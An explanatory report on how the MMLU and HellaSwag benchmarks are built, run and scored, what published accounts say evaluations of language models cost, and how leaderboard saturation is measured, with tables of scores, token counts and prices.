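# The cost of large language model benchmarks, and whether smaller tests rank models the same way

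## How MMLU and HellaSwag are built, run and scored

A large language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. They rank the models by score, the percentage of questions each one answers correctly. Two of the most common benchmarks are MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), an exam covering 57 school, university and professional subjects, and HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the sensible continuation of an everyday scene.

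The full versions of MMLU and HellaSwag each have more than 10,000 questions. A developer who runs them on every new model, prompt wording and checkpoint (a saved copy of a model partway through training) pays for a great deal of computing. This has led to interest in subsets of a few hundred or a few dozen questions that would give the same scores and rank models in the same order as the full benchmark. How well a subset can do this depends partly on where the questions came from and how software scores a model's output.

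### The questions

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU when models were overtaking people on new language tests within about a year of the tests' release. Graduate and undergraduate students collected its 15,908 questions by hand from free online sources, including practice material for the Graduate Record Examination and the US Medical Licensing Examination. Each question has four options. One from high-school mathematics reads "How many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100?" and offers 75, 76, 22 and 23 (the answer is 76). Other questions are a paragraph long. In one law question, a salesman ignores a no-trespassing sign and an explosive charge buried in the driveway injures him. The model must decide whether he can recover damages.

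Hendrycks and colleagues set aside five questions per subject as worked examples and 1,540 for tuning, which left 14,079 in the test split, with at least 100 per subject. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a standard for running such tests, uses a test split of 14,042. Random guessing scores 25%. Crowd workers with no special training scored 34.5%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert performance at about 89.8%, partly from educated guesses. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, scored 43.9% overall, but its results ranged from 69% in US foreign policy to 26% in college chemistry. Because scores vary this much by subject, the mix of subjects in a subset can change the score considerably.

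HellaSwag replaced an easier test called SWAG, in which a model had to choose the next event in a video caption. BERT, a 2018 Google model, soon scored about 86% on SWAG, close to the human 88%. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, found that BERT still got 74.8% when given only the endings, mostly by picking up stylistic traces of machine-written text. HellaSwag kept SWAG's format. Each question gives a situation, from a video caption or the how-to site WikiHow, and four endings, one of which is the real continuation. In one example, a woman is chasing a dog around outside, trying to give it a bath, and in the right ending she gets the dog wet and it runs away again.

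GPT, OpenAI's 2018 model, wrote the wrong endings for HellaSwag, producing far more than the test needed. The team then filtered them in rounds. In each round, they split the data at random, trained BERT on one part to tell real endings from generated ones, ran it on the other part, and replaced the wrong endings it spotted easily with others from the pool. They stopped when BERT's accuracy levelled off. Crowd workers then identified generated endings that seemed realistic to a person, and the team replaced those too. On the finished set of 70,000 questions, people scored 95.6% and BERT scored 47.3%. The filtering used models from 2019, so it doesn't guarantee that the endings are hard for later models.

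Evaluators normally use HellaSwag's validation split, which has 10,042 questions, roughly 3,200 from video captions and 6,800 from WikiHow. Gu and colleagues use a validation split wherever the test answers are not public.

### One run, step by step

To run MMLU, the software writes a prompt with a line naming the subject, then the question, four options labelled A to D, and the word "Answer:". It usually places five worked examples from the same subject, with their answers filled in, before the question. This is called few-shot prompting; a prompt without examples is zero-shot. The examples matter most for base models, which have learned to continue text but have not been trained to follow instructions. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes a model whose most probable next word was "Zygote" when the only valid answers were the letters A to D. Worked examples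 raised GPT-3's MMLU score from 37.7% to 43.9%. The number of examples has varied more for HellaSwag: one well-known leaderboard used ten and another used none, while Gu and colleagues used five that they picked by hand.

Next comes the mark. Under log-likelihood scoring the model writes nothing. The software reads off the probability that the model gives to each possible answer and takes the highest as its choice. For an answer *a* made up of tokens a₁ to aₖ, following a prompt *x*, the quantity is

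log P(a | x) = log P(a₁ | x) + log P(a₂ | x, a₁) + … + log P(aₖ | x, a₁, …, aₖ₋₁)

When the answers are single letters, the sum has only one term, and one run of the model gives the probabilities of all four. The model gets the question about the list right if it gives B a higher probability than the other three letters, even if it gives some unrelated word a higher probability than B.

The sum is biased against longer answers, because every extra token adds another negative number. If a model gives each token of two endings a probability of one quarter, an ending of ten tokens gets −13.9 and an ending of twenty gets −27.7. The usual remedy is to divide the sum by the answer's length, most often the number of characters. Gu and colleagues tested four ways of handling length on HellaSwag with 15 models, and dividing by characters gave the best score for all 15. It raised the score of Llama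 3 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, from 70.3% to 89.5%.

The alternative is to let the model write an answer and compare the text with the correct letter. Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, chose this method because outsiders could not access token probabilities for many commercial models, including Anthropic's Claude 3. However, Claude 3 replied in full sentences, so Mai and Liang had to add an instruction to answer with a single letter, and its prompt no longer matched the prompt for the other models.

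The last step is to average the results, which can be done in two ways for MMLU. The micro average weights all 14,042 questions equally. The macro average is the mean of the 57 subject accuracies, so a question in a subject with only 100 questions counts about two and a half times as much as it would in the micro average. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) calls the micro average correct and warns that the choice can shift results by several points. Gu and colleagues use the macro average, and in their 15 models the two never differ by more than 1.6 points. Anyone estimating a full score from a subset still has to know which average is the target, since a simple random sample of questions estimates the micro average.

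### How much text one pass takes

Running MMLU once in its usual form takes 14,042 prompts. HellaSwag takes more because its endings are whole sentences and the usual prompt does not list them. The software instead attaches each ending to the situation separately and adds up the ending's token probabilities, so it scores four texts per question, or 40,168 in all.

Token counts are rougher. Zellers and colleagues report that the generated endings average 41 tokens for WikiHow and 13 for video captions. If a WikiHow situation takes 60 tokens (it has at most three sentences) and a caption takes 20, a zero-shot pass of HellaSwag comes to about 3.2 million tokens. Ten worked examples add about 800 tokens to each of the 40,168 texts, for a total of about 35 million. MMLU questions range from a line of arithmetic to a page of case history. If they average 100 tokens, a five-shot prompt, which contains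 six questions, has 600. Gu and colleagues cap their inputs at 2,048 tokens and report that only a few MMLU prompts reach that limit, so a five-shot pass should stay below 29 million.

| One pass | Questions | Scored texts | Tokens (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, letters, five examples | 14,042 | 14,042 | 8 million |
| HellaSwag, no examples | 10,042 | 40,168 | 3 million |
| HellaSwag, ten examples | 10,042 | 40,168 | 35 million |

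Most of the tokens in that last figure are repeats. Software that processes the worked examples and the situation once per question, then reuses the result for all four endings, needs to process only about 10 million tokens. The size of a run therefore depends on several things, including the number of questions.

### The answer format changes the score

An evaluator can also run MMLU the way HellaSwag is usually run, leaving the options out of the prompt and scoring the text of each answer ("75", "76" and so on) as a continuation. Researchers call this the cloze format, and they call the version with lettered options the multiple-choice format. Gu and colleagues ran 15 base models both ways on ten benchmarks. The percentages below show how much the format changed the scores of four of those models.

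| Model | MMLU, letters | MMLU, cloze | HellaSwag, letters | HellaSwag, cloze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 28.0 | 42.1 | 27.7 | 79.0 |
| StableLM2-1.6B | 40.4 | 37.1 | 52.4 | 70.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 66.6 | 51.1 | 63.8 | 81.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.8 | 60.7 | 89.1 | 89.5 |

When models answer by choosing a letter, Falcon-7B scores barely above chance and below StableLM2-1.6B on both benchmarks. In the cloze format, it beats StableLM2-1.6B on both. Weak models often encode some knowledge of the subject but cannot yet match an answer to its letter. Strong models can, and they score higher when the prompt lists the options. Gu and colleagues therefore run both formats and keep the higher score. Their standard also fixes the prompt wording, the worked examples and how scoring handles answer length.

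The same thing happens within a single training run. For one 7-billion-parameter model, Gu and colleagues saw letter-format MMLU stay at chance until the model had trained on about 400 billion tokens, while the cloze score was already informative. A smaller model, the 1.7-billion-parameter one in *SmolLM2* (Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues, 2025), needed far longer. Its letter-format score was 29.6% after 6 trillion tokens and 48.9% after 11 trillion, although its cloze score appeared to level off. HellaSwag rose only from 66.2% to 69.3% over the same period. The team changed the training data along the way, so learning the letter format may not account for the whole rise in MMLU, but someone tracking only the cloze score would have missed most of it.

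Differences between software packages can also change scores and rankings. In 2023 users noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored much lower on a public leaderboard than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face, which ran the leaderboard, tested the same models with three implementations of MMLU. LLaMA-65B got 63.7%, 63.6% and 48.8%. The lowest score came from the implementation that scored the letter together with the full text of the answer. Falcon-40B, a rival model, got 52.7% with that implementation, which put it ahead of LLaMA-65B, but it was behind with the other two.

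Scores that companies publish for their own models have the same weakness. Mai and Liang reran MMLU with standard prompts and found gaps of up to five points from the published scores. Claude 2.1 fell from a published 78.5% to 73.5%, which put it below Qwen1.5 72B, whose published score was a point lower than Claude's. Google's headline score for Gemini Ultra was 90.04%, using a special prompting method, but the model scored 83.7% with five ordinary examples.

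Some details matter less. When Gu and colleagues changed the punctuation, the wording of the answer line and three of the five worked examples on three other benchmarks, the average score over the variants stayed within 1.4 points of the original. The large shifts come from the format, the treatment of length and the method of extracting answers. These choices affect a subset's score too, so a subset can only reproduce the full score that the same protocol would have given.

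### Who uses the scores

Companies quote MMLU scores when they release models, and Mai and Liang wrote in May 2024 that virtually all language models came with a prominent one. Developers also use both MMLU and HellaSwag long before release. To choose web text for SmolLM2, Ben Allal and colleagues trained identical models on two collections, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM. The FineWeb-Edu model scored 37.5% on MMLU and 60.1% on HellaSwag, while the DCLM model scored 35.5% and 62.3%. A model trained on a blend of 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM scored 37.0% and 62.2%, and the team started the main run with that blend. They then tested the model after each stage of training and adjusted the data again. Decisions like these depend on differences of about two points, so a smaller test would have to detect differences that small to guide them.

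Leaderboards collect the results of many models tested under one protocol. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, opened in 2023, began as an internal tool for checking experiments and grew into a place to discover new models, as an early participant recalls in Interconnects' *In defense of the open LLM leaderboard*. It runs on the Evaluation Harness, a program maintained by the research group EleutherAI. Its first version ranked open models by an aggregate of six benchmarks, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *Challenging Human-Level Models*. They were MMLU, HellaSwag, ARC (school science, 1,172 questions), WinoGrande (filling a blank with the right noun, 1,267), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions, 817) and GSM8K (arithmetic word problems, 1,319).

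That makes about 29,000 questions. MMLU and HellaSwag account for 84% of them but only a third of the average score, so cutting them saves the most computing. Hugging Face later launched a second version of the leaderboard with harder tests. Its *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explains that models had reached the human baseline on HellaSwag, MMLU and ARC.

HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), from Stanford University, also gathers many tests in a single code base. Two of its editions, HELM Classic and HELM Lite, used only five of MMLU's 57 subjects: abstract algebra, college chemistry, computer security, econometrics and US foreign policy. Mai and Liang's later edition covers all 57, and they note that its scores often differ from those in HELM Lite. Gu and colleagues also shorten HellaSwag, to 1,000 randomly drawn questions, arguing that the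 effects of prompt formatting and similar choices would generally outweigh the extra precision of a full run. Short tests were thus in routine use before anyone knew how closely their rankings would match those of the full tests.

### Measuring how well a subset does

Leaderboards also provide records of many models' answers to the same questions, which researchers use to build subsets. In the standard method, the models with known answers to the full benchmark are called source models. Researchers use their right and wrong answers to choose the questions or to decide how much weight to give each one. New models, called target models, run only on the subset, and a formula uses their answers to estimate what each would have scored on the full benchmark. To check the method, researchers take target models whose full scores they already have, hide those scores during the estimation, and then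 compare them with the estimates.

One of the two main measures used in the comparison is estimation error, the absolute gap between a model's estimated score and its score on the full benchmark. If a model scores 71% on all of MMLU and its estimated score is 68%, the error is three points. Studies usually average this error over the target models.

Rank correlation compares only the order of the models in two lists. Kendall's tau, the simpler version, is based on whether the two lists put each pair of models in the same order. If *C* pairs agree, *D* disagree and there are no ties, tau is (C − D) / (C + D), which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for exactly opposite ones. Spearman's rho has the same range and is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks.

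*How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel et al., 2026) scored six small Norwegian models on the same family of tasks under two different protocols. The tau between the two rankings was −0.6, which means that 12 of the 15 pairs of models switched order. Both runs included every question, so the reversals did not come from removing questions. The protocols differed in several ways, including the answer format, and the tasks were neither MMLU nor HellaSwag.

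A method can do well on error and badly on rank correlation, or the reverse. If a subset scores every model exactly five points too high, the error is five points but tau is 1. If two models score 80.0% and 80.5% on the full benchmark, estimates within half a point of the true scores can still put them in the wrong order. Rank correlation also depends on which models are compared. Models with scores spread from 30% to 80% are easy to order, and a subset that orders them almost perfectly may do little better than chance on two models half a point apart.

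## What published accounts say evaluation costs

Testing models on a subset of a benchmark adds some error to every score, and how much error is worth accepting depends on the cost of the full run. Evaluators rarely publish that cost. One of the most detailed accounts is *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022), which tested 30 models on 42 tasks for the first edition of Stanford's HELM and recorded the tokens, queries and cost for each model.

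### HELM's costs in 2022

Liang and colleagues used 17.4 million queries and 12.2 billion tokens in their tests, about 700 tokens per query. They calculated the cost of testing 17 models from the prices companies charged for API access, a paid connection to a model on the provider's computers. They ran ten open models themselves and counted GPU hours. A GPU hour is an hour's use of one graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most language models. They give no cost for the other three models because the models' owners covered it.

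| Model | Parameters | Tokens (millions) | Cost on HELM |
|---|---|---|---|
| J1-Jumbo | 178 billion | 327 | $10,926 |
| text-davinci-002 | unknown | 467 | $9,337 |
| davinci | 175 billion | 422 | $8,440 |
| ada | 350 million | 423 | $169 |
| code-cushman-001 | 12 billion | 43 | $85 |
| BLOOM | 176 billion | 581 | 4,200 GPU hours |
| OPT | 175 billion | 610 | 3,400 GPU hours |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 611 | 860 GPU hours |
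| GPT-NeoX | 20 billion | 599 | 540 GPU hours |

Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) gives the cost of running HELM as $85 to $10,926 per model. The $85 model specializes in program code and ran only about a tenth as many tokens as the others, so it is a bad guide to the low end. The cheapest general-purpose model cost $168, and the median of the 17 models was $1,128. *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* (Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues, 2023) reports that a broad benchmark can cost over $10,000 or take over 4,000 GPU hours per model. On HELM, only J1-Jumbo and BLOOM reached those levels.

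HELM's published totals are $38,001 for the APIs and about 19,500 GPU hours, but the dollar figures for the individual models add up to $43,230. The difference is three times $1,743, the cost listed for each of Cohere's four models, so the total apparently includes that amount once instead of four times. A Hugging Face article puts the whole project at roughly $100,000, which implies a little over $3 per GPU hour after subtracting the $38,001 for APIs. When the same article prices other benchmarks, it uses $2.50 per hour for an H100, a newer and faster chip. At that rate, HELM would come to about $87,000.

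The amount of work done in a GPU hour also depends on the GPU. GPT-NeoX has more than three times as many parameters as GPT-J and processed about the same amount of text, yet it needed fewer GPU hours. About three quarters of its hours were on A100s, which are data-centre chips, while nine tenths of GPT-J's were on 2080 Tis, older cards made for gaming PCs.

Nobody paid these sums, because the API providers donated credits and the open models ran largely on idle GPUs in university clusters. *HELM* (2022), from Together AI, the company that pooled those GPUs, reports over 60,000 GPU hours for all tests and tuning, compared with 20,000 for the final run. A team starting from scratch could therefore spend much more than the published figures suggest. Liang and colleagues ran every evaluation three times with different worked examples, so a team that ran fewer repeats could also spend less.

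### Testing one model many times

HELM covered finished models, but developers also test unfinished ones, which quickly increases the number of runs. EleutherAI released 154 checkpoints of each of its 16 Pythia models, which come in eight sizes, so that others could study how models change during training. That makes 2,464 versions to test. Running five-shot MMLU once on each would take 35 million prompts and about 21 billion tokens, more than all of HELM.

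Perlitz and colleagues, citing Pythia, write that testing checkpoints may even cost more than pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from raw text. Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as reading it, because the software also has to work out how to adjust the model. Each Pythia model trained on about 300 billion tokens, which is equivalent to reading 900 billion. By this rough calculation, testing would need to use 5.8 billion tokens at each of the 154 checkpoints to match the computation of training. GPT-J used 0.6 billion on HELM, so a test of that size at every checkpoint would add about 10% to the computation of training, and a pass of MMLU would add 0.14%.

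Testing could still take more GPU hours than training if the evaluation software used the hardware much less efficiently, or if the tests were much larger than HELM. Hugging Face adds that evaluation becomes the largest use of computing for small models. Model size cancels out in the calculation above, so the cause would have to be something else, such as shorter training runs or the time needed to load each checkpoint.

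Researchers can also evaluate fewer checkpoints. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) tested between 61 and 94 checkpoints from each of six models on six benchmarks. This still required evaluating at least 366 checkpoints, for a total of more than 2,000 benchmark runs.

### Long answers and long tasks

A model that answers with a single letter writes one token, while a reasoning model first writes out its working, often thousands of tokens, and the provider charges for them all. Output tokens also cost more than input tokens, because a model can read a prompt's tokens in parallel but has to write its answer one token at a time. For both models that OpenAI released in November 2026, an output token costs five times as much as an input token.

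Artificial Analysis, a company that runs independent tests of models, published some of its own costs in 2025. DeepLearning.AI's *Benchmarking Costs Climb* reports that OpenAI's reasoning model o1 generated over 44 million tokens on seven benchmarks and cost $2,767 to test. GPT-4o, which does no explicit reasoning, generated about 5.5 million and cost $109. Testing o1 cost 25 times as much for eight times as many tokens, so its higher price per token also contributed to the difference. In all, Artificial Analysis spent about $5,200 on 12 reasoning models and $2,400 on more than 80 others, or roughly $430 and $30 per model.

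Users can now choose how much effort many models put into reasoning. In *GPT-6 Astra*, Artificial Analysis gives results for an OpenAI model from September 2026 at five effort levels on its own Intelligence Index, a collection of nine tests. From the lowest level to the highest, the model's output rose from 10.3 million to 54.3 million tokens, its score from 43 to 57, and its average cost per task from $1.42 to $6.24. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* reports that the Anthropic model of that name wrote 110 million tokens and cost $10.85 per task. A full run of an earlier version of the index cost $9,940 for Claude Fable 5 and $4,970 for Claude Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder.

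Long answers can make even a small test expensive. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports typical answers of 5,000 to 30,000 tokens. Running GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, once across the models in that study cost about $180, although most of the models were cheap.

Tests of agents cost far more per question. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser, and the software that connects it to those tools is called a scaffold. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports spending about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts, using nine models and nine benchmarks. Each attempt cost $1.84 on average and used about 115,000 tokens. Cost varies greatly with the combination of model and scaffold. Hugging Face reports that on a benchmark of web tasks, one combination scored 40% for $1,577 and another scored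 42% for $171. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reused the leaderboard's data after it had grown to 242 agent runs costing about $46,000 in total. The median cost of running one agent on eight of the benchmarks was roughly $800. Researchers can shorten agent tests too, but by much smaller factors than they can shorten sets of short questions.

### Falling prices

The research group Epoch AI has estimated that the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score falls many-fold each year, though the rate varies widely between benchmarks.

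According to HELM, testing davinci in 2022 took 422 million tokens and cost $8,440, or $20 per million. Simon Willison (2026) lists DeepSeek V4 Flash, a far stronger open model, at $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.27 per million output tokens. At those prices, 422 million tokens would cost between $59 and $114, depending on how many were output.

Epoch's estimate holds the score fixed. The cost of testing the best current model has not fallen in the same way. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 cost 20% more per task than Claude Fable 5, even though Anthropic had cut the price of rereading stored text by 75%. OpenAI priced GPT-6 Astra at two and a half times its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026).

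Cheaper models catch up quickly, though. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's score at about 15% of the cost per task, less than three months after Astra came out. This saves less for a leaderboard that always adds the newest models than for a developer who only needs to test models at one level of ability.

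### The price of an MMLU pass

With 600 tokens in each five-shot prompt, the 14,042 questions of MMLU come to 8.43 million tokens of input. If the model replies with a single letter, it writes about 14,000 tokens in all. If it writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning per question, it writes 14.04 million. The cost of a pass is

cost = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

GPT-6.2 Sol costs $2 per million tokens of input and $10 per million of output. A pass with direct answers costs 8.43 × $2 + 0.014 × $10, or about $17. With reasoning, it costs 8.43 × $2 + 14.04 × $10, or about $157. The table adds DeepSeek V4 Flash and OpenAI's most expensive current model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which costs $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million of output. The last two columns are for a developer who tests 100 checkpoints with five prompt wordings each, or 500 passes.

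| Model | One pass, direct | One pass, reasoning | 500 passes, direct | 500 passes, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $1.18 | $4.97 | $590 | $2,500 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $17 | $157 | $8,500 | $79,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $68 | $629 | $34,000 | $315,000 |

These estimates use list prices without discounts. A developer would run its own checkpoints on its own hardware, so API prices are only a proxy for its computing costs, and they may well include a profit. Some reasoning models also write some reasoning regardless of the prompt, and for those models the figures for direct answers are too low.

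Records of real runs also suggest that a single pass is cheap. The main experiment in *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) made 16,564 short calls to eight models, most of them small or inexpensive. The calls used 9.4 million tokens, slightly more than a pass of MMLU, and cost $5.35. Open models are also cheap to run. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026), Qwen3.8-27B processed 135 million prompt tokens in 17.4 hours of A100 time. At that rate, it would finish MMLU in about an hour.

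Someone who wants one MMLU score for one model saves very little money by using a subset. A 100-question subset would cut the cost for GPT-6.2 Sol from $17 to 12 cents. But with reasoning and 500 passes, the same subset would cut the cost from $79,000 to $560.

### Who has trouble paying

Using more benchmarks also raises the cost, as does running them repeatedly. *MedHELM* (2025), a medical version of HELM, has 35 benchmarks. Its estimates range from $805 for GPT-4o mini to $1,806 for the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, and one update of the leaderboard with nine models would cost about $11,739. Hugging Face calculates that running every test on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard eight times, to measure how consistent the agents are, would raise its cost from $40,000 to about $320,000.

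Large developers can afford these evaluations. Even the highest figure in the MMLU table is less than 1% of the $50 million to $100 million that Hugging Face gives as the cost of training a leading model. Testing their own checkpoints is a larger concern, because it takes GPU time away from training.

Outsiders who want to check developers' results have more trouble paying for evaluations. Hugging Face lists academic groups, AI safety institutes and journalists among them, and *Benchmarking Costs Climb* adds startups. In 2022, Liang and colleagues tested how changes in the prompt affected scores, but left every commercial model out of those experiments because of the expense. They had too many prompts to run, so a smaller set of questions would have helped. Outsiders may struggle to pay for even one run of the most expensive agent tests.

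### Differences in accounting

The published figures are good enough to show orders of magnitude, but comparing them more closely is risky. One reason is caching, in which a provider stores the result of processing text that many requests begin with and can then charge less for reusing it. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) recalculated the costs of coding runs on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and found that one run's published cost of $489.29 should have been $41.76, because the leaderboard had accounted for cached prompts incorrectly.

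Caching affects cost most when a model's input is much longer than its output. GPT-6 Astra's run of the Intelligence Index used 1.68 billion input tokens, 31 times its output, because more than half of the tests involve multi-step tasks. At $50 per million tokens, the output cost about $2,700. The input would cost $16,800 at the full price of $10 per million, or $1,680 if all of it qualified for the 90% discount on cached text. Artificial Analysis (2026) began including cached input in its cost figures in June 2026, and its methodology now combines the providers' token counts with live measurements of how often each model's cache is used.

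A model's cost per task can also rise because the tests change. In late September, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) put GPT-6 Astra at $3.26 per task with maximum effort. The later figure of $6.24 is nearly twice as high, although the model's token prices were the same. Between the two figures, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed three tests from the index, added two and revised three others.

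The figures also differ because evaluators choose to count different things. *MedHELM*'s figures are upper bounds because they assume that every answer is as long as the rules allow, and they include the cost of the models that grade the answers. *Reasoning Shift* gives an upper limit of 1,000 A100 hours for its additional analyses, including failed runs, while HELM's 19,500 hours leave out the earlier tests and tuning. Nearly all the dollar figures leave out staff time. Kapoor and colleagues say that, before they built shared software for the work, setting up one agent benchmark could take a person a week.

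### Sharing results

Evaluators could also save money by repeating fewer of each other's tests. Hugging Face points out that a developer, a university group, an auditor and a journalist may all pay to run the same model on the same benchmark, then publish only a percentage that nobody else can build on. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of evaluation researchers, has set up Every Eval Ever, a project to collect detailed results in a common format. The project includes software that converts the output of HELM and the Evaluation Harness. Liang and colleagues had already released all of HELM's prompts and model outputs, and Kapoor and colleagues shared the full logs of their agents.

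Hugging Face argues that using each expensive result twice would save more than all methods of shortening tests combined. This may be true of agent tests, where a single run can cost thousands of dollars and shortening helps less. It seems unlikely to be true of MMLU, where using a result twice halves the cost and a subset of 100 questions cuts it by a factor of 140. Shared results are also useful only if the new evaluator wants the same prompt format and scoring method, which can change a score by tens of points.

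Shared results cannot replace a run on a developer's private checkpoints, because nobody else has tested those checkpoints. They can make the run shorter, because researchers can build smaller tests from answers that public leaderboards have already collected. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* used data on question difficulty from the Open LLM Leaderboard to choose questions for checkpoints that had never appeared there.

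## What leaderboards show about saturation

A full benchmark run helps someone choose between models only if their scores differ by more than the measurement error. On MMLU and HellaSwag, the strongest models now score so close together that the differences often don't exceed this error. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best models score near its ceiling and their scores no longer reliably distinguish them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* and found high saturation in 29.

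### Scores since release

The table gives published scores, in percent, for some leading models. Different teams produced the scores with different prompts, so small gaps between rows mean little.

| Model | Year | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 2018 | – | 47.3 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 43.9 | 79.3 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 86.4 | 95.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2024 | 86.8 | 95.4 |
| o3 | 2025 | 92.9 | – |

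The top MMLU score rose by 42.5 points in the two and a half years between GPT-3's result and GPT-4's, but by only 6.5 in the next two years. By mid-2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B all scored about 88%. Models cannot get much closer to 100%, partly because the answer key is wrong for some questions. HellaSwag saturated sooner. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus both came within 0.3 points of the human score of 95.6%, and the two models differ by about ten questions out of 10,042.

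Developers then stopped quoting HellaSwag and MMLU for their best models. OpenAI left HellaSwag out of its GPT-4o announcement in May 2024, and Anthropic left it out for Claude 3.5 Sonnet a month later. MMLU lasted a little longer, until Anthropic switched to a harder version, MMLU-Pro, in October 2024 and Google did the same with Gemini 2.0 that December. All three companies have since reported scores on MMMLU, a translation of MMLU into 14 languages. Developers still use both original tests for base models, which score lower. DeepSeek-V3's base model, from December 2024, scored 87.1% on MMLU and 88.9% on HellaSwag.

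### The tests that replaced them

MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions in 14 subjects, with ten options each, so guessing scores 10% instead of the 25% expected with four options. GPT-4o scored 72.6% on it in 2024. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a Google model from November 2025, ranks first on Artificial Analysis' *MMLU-Pro Benchmark* with 89.8%. The same model at a lower reasoning setting and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 both have 89.5%. This 0.3-point gap is smaller than the typical chance error in such a difference, about 0.4 points on a test this long. In January 2026, Artificial Analysis removed MMLU-Pro from its Intelligence Index, along with two other tests that the top models had largely mastered.

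Scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, have also risen close to the maximum. GPT-4 scored 38.8% when the test came out in November 2023. AI Stats, an unofficial tracker of scores that developers report, lists 94.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in February 2026 and 92.8% for GPT-5.4 in March, a difference of three questions.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, separated the leading models better, with 11.4 points between first and fifth place when Akhtar's team collected its data in late 2025. Developers have also added tests of agents, such as SWE-bench, in which a model repairs real software. These tests cost much more per question than MMLU, so replacing a saturated test with one of them can make evaluation more expensive even if the new test has fewer questions.

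### An index of saturation

To find benchmarks that developers use, Akhtar and colleagues searched 61 reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba and others published between January 2022 and November 2025. The reports named 190 benchmarks. The team kept text-only tests with clear scoring rules and usable leaderboards, and generally required each to appear in at least five reports. It then added a few to fill gaps, such as multilingual tests. The final 60 include MMLU and HellaSwag. Twenty-three researchers recorded each benchmark's age, size, authorship and other properties.

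For each benchmark, the team took the five best scores on a public leaderboard. Let s₁ be the best score and s₅ the fifth best, both written as fractions, and let n be the number of questions. The index S comes from three steps:

SE = √[ (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n ]

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the gap between the two models' scores, which is the typical size of the chance error in that gap. R is the gap divided by SE. If the first and fifth models have the same score, R is 0 and S is 1. S falls towards 0 as the gap grows. The team calls a benchmark highly saturated if S is at least 0.7, and calls saturation "very high" if S is at least 0.9. S reaches 0.7 when the gap is less than about 0.6 standard errors. Of the 29 benchmarks that reached 0.7, 14 also reached 0.9.

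The paper plots the index for all 60 benchmarks but tabulates it for only five, which don't include MMLU or HellaSwag. As a realistic example for MMLU, suppose the best model scores 93% and the fifth scores 91%, with both answering all 14,042 questions. The two s(1 − s) terms are 0.0651 and 0.0819, which add up to 0.147. Dividing that by the square root of 14,042, about 118.5, and taking the square root of the result gives a standard error of 0.0352, or 3.5 points. R is then 0.02 / 0.0352, or 0.57, and S is 0.72, so MMLU would be highly saturated.

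The usual formula for a standard error divides by n, not √n. Using n = 14,042 instead of √n = 118.5, the standard error is 0.32 points, the gap is 6.2 standard errors, and S is practically zero. MMLU would then be among the least saturated benchmarks, based on the same two scores.

### Whether the verdicts survive a change of formula

Akhtar and colleagues chose √n so that the size of a test would not dominate the index. The formula gives MMLU the precision of a test with 118 questions. The next table repeats the calculation for the five benchmarks with tabulated results, first with the published formula and then with the true number of questions.

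| Benchmark | Questions | Gap, first to fifth (points) | S, published | S with true n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | 0.0002 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | below 0.0001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | below 0.0001 |

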